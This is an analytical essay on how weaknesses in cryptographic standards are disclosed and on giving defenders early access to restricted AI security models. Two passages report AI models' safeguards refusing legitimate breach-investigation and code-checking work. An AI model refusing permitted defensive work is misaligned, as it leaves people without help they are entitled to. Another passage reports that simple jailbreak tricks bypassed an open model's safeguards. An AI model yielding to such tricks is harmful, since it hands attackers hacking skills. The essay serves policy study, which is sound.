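In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), the shared standard that turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses of computers. An attacker could plant false answers and send people to the wrong sites. Nobody owns DNS, but a fairly small number of organisations write most of its software. Sixteen experts met at Microsoft in March, and on 8 July the main makers released their patches together.

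Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate until he gave the details at a conference on 6 August. On 21 July one of them published a nearly correct guess, and a company that knew the details then confirmed it by mistake. The details had stayed secret for 13 days after the patch, and working attack code appeared within days.

The 2008 DNS patches made forgery much harder without changing the standard, so each operator could install them independently. DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS answers, is the more complete remedy. It needs cooperation from everyone involved, from the operators of the DNS root to the owners of individual domain names, and many names still don't use it.

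SHA-1, a hash function, had no partial repair of this kind. Cryptographers showed in 2005 that it was weaker than its designers had intended. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, published the first collision, two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Somebody who can make such pairs could get the harmless file signed and then attach the signature to the other one.

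The researchers followed Google's disclosure policy and withheld the code for making more pairs of files with the same SHA-1 hash for 90 days. Nobody could repair SHA-1 in that time, so the delay only gave people who still used it a last chance to stop. They also released a free tool that detects files made with their technique. The two published files caused some damage even without the code. A developer added them to the code repository of WebKit, the browser engine behind Apple's Safari, as a test, and the repository stopped working properly because its software assumed that two files would never share a hash.

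Browser makers were already phasing out SHA-1, which limited the harm. NIST has given US agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it altogether, 25 years after the first serious warning.

### AI and 1024-bit RSA

RSA is a widely used method for encryption and for digital signatures, which let a computer check who a message or software update came from. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is used in the public key. A 1024-bit key has just over 300 digits, and a 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, has just over 600.

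On 6 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by people, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), the cryptographers Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé worked with the company's researchers.

Many systems add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it, to make signatures harder to forge. Two AI agents found that padding gives no extra protection if an attacker controls a large enough part of what a device signs. In a closed simulation, they forged one signature with the equivalent of 391 years of computing on a single processor core, compared with 1,380 years in another group's September experiment. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) attributes the reduction mainly to better code and organisation. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and finished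 in under four days, whereas the earlier experiment took five months. A real attacker would also need the device to answer about four billion requests.

The other weakness would help somebody who wants to break many keys. An attacker can reuse one large calculation for all keys of the same length, and the agents' method cuts the average computation for each additional key by a factor of about 30. Antipov notes that this figure comes from a mathematical model and that nobody has yet written the program. The preparation alone would take about as much computation as breaking one key, so the method would not help an attacker with a single target.

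DeepMind published the work in two technical papers and attacked no real system. Neither WATTBA nor Antipov mentions withholding anything or warning makers of affected products early. Publishing openly seems right here. NIST's recommendations have long ruled out making new signatures with 1024-bit keys, so users have had years of notice, and there was no patch to prepare in secret. But the same recommendations still allow people to check old signatures. An old device may check its updates with a built-in 1024-bit key that its manufacturer can no longer replace, and its owner can do little about the weakness except buy another device.

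In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor an 896-bit key, the second record in 16 days. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli says large advances of this kind usually took years or decades. However, Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that 2048-bit keys remain out of reach for ordinary computers.

### Proving a result without publishing it

Google used a different approach in March 2026, when its Quantum AI group reported that a future quantum computer could break elliptic-curve signatures with far fewer resources than previously estimated. Owners of bitcoin and ether use these signatures to approve payments. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines, and none powerful enough for this attack exists yet. Nobody has reported that AI made the finding, but AI companies could disclose their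 own findings in the same way.

Google told the US government first. It then published its estimates but withheld the circuits, the programs that the quantum computer would run. It instead published a zero-knowledge proof that backs up the estimates, according to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

1. The finder writes a checking program that anyone may read. It takes a secret circuit, counts its parts, runs it on test inputs and compares the results with the correct answers.
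2. The test inputs come from a hash calculation that includes the circuit itself. Changing the circuit changes the inputs, so the finder can't pick convenient ones.
3. The finder runs the program on the secret circuit. A cryptographic tool turns that run into a short proof that the program ran correctly and every test passed.
4. Anyone can verify the proof on an ordinary computer. They learn that the finder has a circuit of the stated size that passed, and nothing else about it.

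According to Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography company, Google's proof shows that a circuit of the claimed size gave correct answers on 9,024 sampled inputs. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the circuit works. A circuit that failed on a share *p* of all inputs would pass every test with probability (1 − *p*)^9024. That probability is less than 1 in 10^39 for a failure rate of 1 percent, but about 41 percent for a rate of 0.01 percent, so the tests could easily miss rare errors.

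The proof also depends on the checking program being free of bugs. In April, Trail of Bits found several bugs in Google's program and used them to produce a proof of a better result than Google's without having a better circuit. Google repaired the program, and Trail of Bits accepts in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that the scientific claims still hold. But anyone who trusted the proof before the repair was relying on a program that could certify false results.

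Even a perfect proof covers only the circuit, which performs one basic step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. The estimate that an early quantum computer might break a key in as little as nine minutes also depends on assumptions about machines that nobody has built. And proving that a method exists doesn't show how hard it would be for someone else to find it.

Google's withheld circuits were not very hard to reproduce. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other people matched and then beat them within two months. According to Coinlive, the founder of EigenCloud said that two students with AI agents had got about 80 percent of the way in a weekend. Withholding the circuits therefore gave little protection, and nobody could have used them during those two months anyway. The proof was still useful because it gave people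 a reason to take the warning seriously before anyone had published the method.

### Why standards need earlier warnings

Attackers may need only days to exploit a published software flaw. Exploiting a weakness in a cryptographic standard may require a computer that nobody has built, but users need years to replace the standard. A few insiders can't prepare that change in secret, because every maker, operator and owner has to plan their own part of it.

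The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to a comparison of three periods: the years that data must stay secret (*x*), the years needed to replace the encryption (*y*), and the years until somebody can break it (*z*). If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, attackers can record some data now and decrypt it while it still needs to be secret. If medical records must stay private for 15 years and replacing the encryption takes 7, the warning has to come at least 22 years before the attack. Stored data doesn't create this problem for signatures, but forged signatures become dangerous as soon as forgery is possible.

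Estimates of how large a quantum computer attackers would need to break RSA encryption are falling. In 2012 researchers thought breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2019 the estimate was 20 million, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. An executive order from June 2026 requires US agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by 2031, and to finish the whole move by 2035.

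AI has also found weaknesses in the replacements. In July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Mythos Preview model had found a flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK's designers had learned of the flaw in June. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, that the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours, and that the designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. Withdrawing it was easy because no production system used it. The same finding in a standard already in use would create years of work for its users, so candidate standards are among the best things to test with AI models.

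Anthropic's next result was a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main quantum-resistant standards, which organisations have begun to adopt. On 16 November it showed the attack to several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), who published their assessment two weeks later. The US government also learned of the attack before the public did.

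CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) judges the attack far from practical. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 steps, a number with over 300 digits, against even the smallest versions of the standards. It matters because it suggests that making the standards larger in a certain way would add much less security than experts had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort.

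The review was careful, but rumours started before it ended. Somebody shared a link to CIRG's unpublished statement, and speculation spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining the claim. The leak caused needless alarm, but nobody could use it to break anything, whereas a leaked hint about PHP could lead an attacker to the flaw within hours.

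Government warnings then added to the confusion. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They did not name the systems, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence of AI breaking modern encryption. A vague warning can persuade organisations to start a general upgrade that they should make anyway, but it doesn't identify which system to replace first.

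| Weakness | Could attackers use it when it became public? | What the finders withheld |
|---|---|---|
| DNS, 2008 | Yes | The details, for 13 of a planned 29 days after the patch |
| SHA-1, 2017 | Only at great expense | The code, for 90 days |
| Elliptic-curve signatures, March 2026 | No, it needs a powerful quantum computer | The circuits |
| 1024-bit RSA, November 2026 | Only at great expense and in special conditions | Nothing reported |
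| Structured lattices, November 2026 | No | The results, during two weeks of private review |
| BN254 curve, December 2026 | Yes, according to the Ethereum Foundation | The method |

Keeping the method secret makes most sense for DNS and BN254, where an attacker could act before users had time to switch. For the others, a short private review by outside experts is enough to catch mistakes and agree on advice. Publishing the full result after that lets every user judge how urgently they need to switch.

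CIRG also recommends designing systems so that owners can quickly replace a single cryptographic scheme, and combining schemes based on different mathematics so that one discovery doesn't break everything. Many old devices can't be changed this way because their cryptography is fixed in hardware. The NSA suggests longer RSA keys, such as 3,072 bits, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. It also warns that equipment bought now without quantum-resistant protection could need costly hardware replacement later.

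## Should defenders get the strongest auditing models first?

Anthropic found the weakness in HAWK with Mythos Preview, a model it had chosen not to release to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations instead, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. Coordinated disclosure works only if defenders learn of a flaw before attackers do, and giving defenders the model first is meant to preserve that lead.

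### The idea of differential access

The policy literature calls the broader idea differential access. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon helped coin the term in a May 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), they explain that the "differential" is the gap between attackers and defenders. Differential access involves both keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers and getting useful ones to defenders.

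Under the 2025 paper's method, an AI company first rates how good its model is at hacking, on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-funded state). The highest score in any area counts, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is a 5. The company then looks at each defender and asks how many other people depend on it and whether it can use the model securely. The answers point to one of three approaches:

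- **Promote access** suits lower-risk abilities, and cases where open models can already do as much. The company releases the model openly, or pays and helps defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access** suits medium and higher risks. The company checks who its users are and sorts them into tiers. A major operating-system maker might get nearly everything, a small security firm a partly unlocked model, and everyone else the ordinary version.
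- **Deny by default** is for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state. A few vetted defenders get in, and the company watches what they do with it.

One of the paper's examples for the last approach is a system that finds and exploits flaws so quickly that the current disclosure process becomes obsolete. Even then, the paper advises against denying everyone access. Attackers can use open models, steal a strong one or build their own, so a total ban could leave defenders worse off than attackers.

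### Who got in

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists the first partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, which Zemlin runs. By late May the project had about 50 partners. Anthropic chose the first ones because they build or maintain software that much of the internet and other essential infrastructure relies on, so fixing their code also protects people outside the programme.

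OpenAI gave access to more people. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that OpenAI first offered vetted experts a security model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI followed it with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both companies also have programmes for people whose legitimate work triggers a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests.

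| Programme | Who gets in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations that Anthropic selected | Mythos Preview and usage credits |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Vetted companies and independent security professionals, in tiers | Models tuned for security work |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Professionals with a legitimate purpose, such as research on flaws | Anthropic's models without certain safeguards |
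| Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Open-source projects that apply | Engineers who use the strongest models for them, plus accounts and credits |

Small open-source projects mostly received findings rather than access to the strongest model. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. In Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits engineers work with GPT-5.5-Cyber, while the projects get ordinary paid accounts, credits and conditional access to OpenAI's code-scanning tool. Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, wrote that Glasswing was designed to give maintainers its tools for free. The Foundation's membership gives open source a voice in the programme, though a volunteer who maintains one library has much less say than the Foundation's chief executive.

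No blockchain project is among Glasswing's first partners or the nine projects that OpenAI named when it announced Patch the Planet. The best-documented blockchain finding of the year, the second Zcash flaw, came from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Client developers should rank high on the 2025 paper's first test, because a few dozen people write the software that secures enormous sums. They do worse on vetting, because it requires people to show who they are and some of those who protect blockchains won't, such as awemany, who reported the Bitcoin flaw of 2018.

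Most governments also lacked access to the strongest auditing models, so they had to wait to use them to check their hospitals' software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute received access to Anthropic's Mythos, and that the EU said it was offered access only after talks with the company. OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its security model.

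### How long the head start lasts

The restricted period ends when the company releases a model of the same class to everyone, or when somebody else publishes the weights of one.

The first happened on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. On 22 May Anthropic had written that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for such a release, so it either developed them in 18 days or was already close. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. If they work, an attacker who buys access doesn't get the full ability, and defenders keep their head start over that attacker.

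Some evidence suggests that defenders do get the strongest auditing models first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of simple tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The tricks worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and never on the protected Claude models. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a patient attacker would try more than simple tricks.

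Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many hacking tests. Counted from the start of Glasswing, that gap ends between 7 October and 7 November.

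Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, day 129 of Glasswing. By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues had concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Epoch's index suggests this was a little early, since no company had announced anything like Mythos Preview six or seven months before August. The question was settled by November, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compared it on three simulated networks with Mythos 5, which had succeeded Mythos Preview in June. So the defenders' head start over people with downloadable models lasted between four and eight months.

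Defenders' head start may have been much shorter against a state, since a state with its own models doesn't need to wait for anyone else to release one. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that, according to most assessments, China will have similar abilities within slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already.

Defenders also have to audit their code again with each generation of models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. It succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra may find flaws in code where Mythos Preview found none in April.

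### How long defenders need

A head start is long enough for a particular flaw if users have the fix before it ends. If the head start lasts *H* days and a flaw takes *L* days to go from report to protection, the defender must report it by day *H* − *L*. With a 63-day head start and a 135-day repair, the defender would have to report the flaw at least 72 days before the head start began.

The table uses 63 days for the wait until Fable 5 and 180 to 210 days for Epoch's six to seven months.

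| Case | Days needed after the report | Last useful day to report, 63-day head start | Last useful day to report, 180 to 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days to fix and 45 to install | 135 | None | Day 45 to 75 |
| Anthropic's rule for serious flaws from 2027, 30 days to fix and 30 to install | 60 | Day 3 | Day 120 to 150 |
| PHP, up to the release of the fix | 71 | None | Day 109 to 139 |
| Bitcoin Core's wait after a fix ships, for serious flaws | About 365 | None | None |
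| Immutable contract | No fix possible | None | None |

The first row supports restrictions longer than 63 days, or at least safeguards that still hold after a general release. It also shows the importance of starting early. At the old pace, defenders had six to eleven weeks to find, check and report everything, and a flaw reported in July was already late. In practice, the backlog of reported flaws waiting for patches was the larger problem. On 2 November, day 209, only 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had a patch.

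Anthropic's shorter deadlines appear to solve this only where maintainers can fix a serious flaw in 30 days. In those cases, a flaw reported in the fourth month would still be fixed before the head start ends. Otherwise, the flaw becomes public sooner, before it is fixed, and the head start helps no one.

Even with paid staff, PHP took a little over two months to fix the flaw. This supports scanning first the code that is hardest to repair, because a basic component with many users will take longest to fix. Counting from April, Calif's report arrived on day 126 and the fix on day 197. The fix came within Epoch's window if the gap is seven months but not if it is six, and website owners still had to install it.

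The comparison supports giving Bitcoin Core developers the strongest auditing models as early as possible, but that may not be enough, because many node operators take more than a year to upgrade and no company has offered a head start that long. Six months could be enough to get a fix to the miners.

Early access to the strongest auditing models can't help defenders patch an immutable contract, but it gives developers time to check contracts they haven't deployed yet and users time to move money out of old ones. Moving that money has become more urgent as models have improved. Ten earlier models together exploited 51 percent of the contracts in SCONE-bench, while Mythos Preview exploited every flaw Anthropic tried it on, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

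The days spent installing a fix have also become more dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the flaws and built attacks on six recent releases. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and only required a visitor to load a web page. Mozilla is one of the fastest organisations in the record at repairing its own code, but it still had a gap between writing a fix and delivering it. Once a model like this is freely available, a defender who wrote a patch during the head start but did not deliver it in that time has gained much less than it seems.

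### What the restricted model added

If publicly available models were already finding most of the flaws, restricting Mythos Preview did little except keep it from honest people. Epoch AI's June review, the most careful attempt to check this, separates finding a flaw from building a working exploit for it, two skills that Anthropic's announcement had put together.

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend on exploits. Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and put the model some seven months ahead, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were equal, based partly on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and on benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the top.

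Epoch could not show a comparable jump in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May, but this may not reflect a better model. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The security company AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, which several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

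curl is an unusually hard case, as Epoch notes, so it says less about the many projects that nobody had scanned. The review also found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better than older models, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. That matters a great deal to a maintainer with a long queue, even though the model still often rated flaws too high.

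The review therefore gives a reason to restrict the skill of building exploits and to spread the skill of finding flaws as widely as possible. But the two skills aren't fully separate. Maintainers increasingly demand a working demonstration before they will look at a report, and the Ethereum Foundation discards reports without one. A safeguard that stops a model from building exploits also stops an honest finder from meeting that demand.

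Victims of attacks have run into the same problem. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach because the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Madhavapeddy had met the same refusal while checking OCaml code. Verification programmes are the obvious remedy, but a victim can't wait for approval during a break-in.

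Z.ai presents open release as the better answer because it says an open world needs an "open shield". It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects whose maintainers ask. This approach reaches people whom Glasswing left out, and anyone can download the model without applying. Z.ai concedes that it can't control what users do with the weights, and the Firefox experiment gives a reasonable indication of what they can do. Maintainers who accept the scan may also want to consider that Z.ai works under China's disclosure rules, which encourage people who find flaws to tell a government ministry. They can avoid this by running the model on their own computers.

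### Companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic chose which organisations to protect first, and it has a commercial interest in that choice. The $100 million in credits can be spent only on its own models. It gave open-source organisations $4 million in cash, of which $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners who rebuild their security work around a model during a free trial may well keep paying for it. Claiming that a model is too dangerous to release is also good advertising, and outsiders can't easily check the claim, as Ee and Kraprayoon point out.

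Somebody had to choose who got access first, and Anthropic's list is hard to fault on reach because it begins with the makers of the main operating systems and cloud services. A flaw repaired by Apple or Microsoft protects more people than one repaired almost anywhere else. OpenAI's competing programme also lets a defender rejected by one company try the other. The case for Anthropic's approach is weaker further down the list, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is well placed to know which water utility or factory most needs help. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the US government should choose some of the participants because it has classified information about threats and knows which systems its own work depends on.

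Letting governments choose who gets access also has drawbacks. The agencies that choose may want to keep some flaws secret for their own use, and developers of a privacy currency might rather apply to a company than to an intelligence service. Published criteria, a deadline for answering applications and places reserved for projects without a company behind them would improve the process, whoever chooses.

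An organisation with a restricted model can also search other people's code, and for a while it may be the only one that knows about a flaw in a competitor's product. If the flaw is in a blockchain, someone who knows about it can profit without stealing anything, by selling the coins before the news comes out. Partners appear to have spent most of their effort on their own software, which limits the danger. The developer can also see how customers use a model that runs on its machines, which is impossible with downloaded weights.

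That leaves the developer itself. Anthropic probably knows of more unpatched flaws than any partner does. It would be reasonable to give access only to those who agree to report any flaw they find in somebody else's code within a few days and not to trade on it. The company running the programme should accept the same condition.

Attackers could also get access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricting a model makes it a target, and that its security depends on the developer, the contractors and every partner. Stolen weights are a greater worry than stolen accounts, because the developer can close an account but nobody can take back the weights. Defenders would then lose their head start. The 2025 paper replies that the weights could be stolen anyway, and that denying access to all defenders would leave them unprepared if that happened.

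### Access with the labour to use it

The most damaging complaint about these programmes is that they speed up finding flaws, which was already fast. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think the programmes focus too heavily on this step, which creates more openings for attackers if the people downstream can't install the repairs. Hospitals and power companies run their systems day and night, so each patch causes a disruption, and many patches aren't worth the disruption.

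The complaint largely fails when the finder can also fix the code. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release during Glasswing. OpenAI reports that its staff found a flaw in Firefox while testing GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers win prizes for breaking into software. Five of the six entrants registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. Presumably at least some of them had been relying on the same flaw, in which case a fix a week later would have come too late.

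Most organisations can't do this on their own. Ee and Kraprayoon compare the restricted period to a lockdown, which is useful only if somebody develops and distributes a vaccine in the meantime. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay to turn models into tools that work in, say, a water company, and send people to install them. One existing example is UPGRADE, a US programme spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest placing engineers with the organisations that need them, perhaps through a national service scheme, because a small utility can't outbid a bank for security staff.

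Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models, which is affordable for one search of an operating system but not for constant checks across thousands of small networks. They recommend also negotiating access to cheaper models, and building systems that suggest other protections when an operator can't patch. Older and smaller models find many of the same flaws, so a hospital may get better protection from running a second-best model it can afford every week than from using the best one for a month.

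Patch the Planet is the closest existing thing to this approach for open source. Its engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a complete automated testing system in under a day, a job that Trail of Bits estimates would normally take several weeks. They also had a model write code to run several implementations of one protocol against each other, since a difference in behaviour often means that one of them has a bug. This early work suggests that engineers can add tools that, unlike a list of findings, keep catching mistakes after the engineers leave.

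That second technique would suit Ethereum's eleven clients, especially before an upgrade, when a few weeks' head start helps defenders more than a six-month one would afterwards.

Embedding engineers still does nothing for an abandoned library until somebody takes it over. It also doesn't protect money in old smart contracts, where the useful work would be tracing the owners and planning how to rescue the funds.
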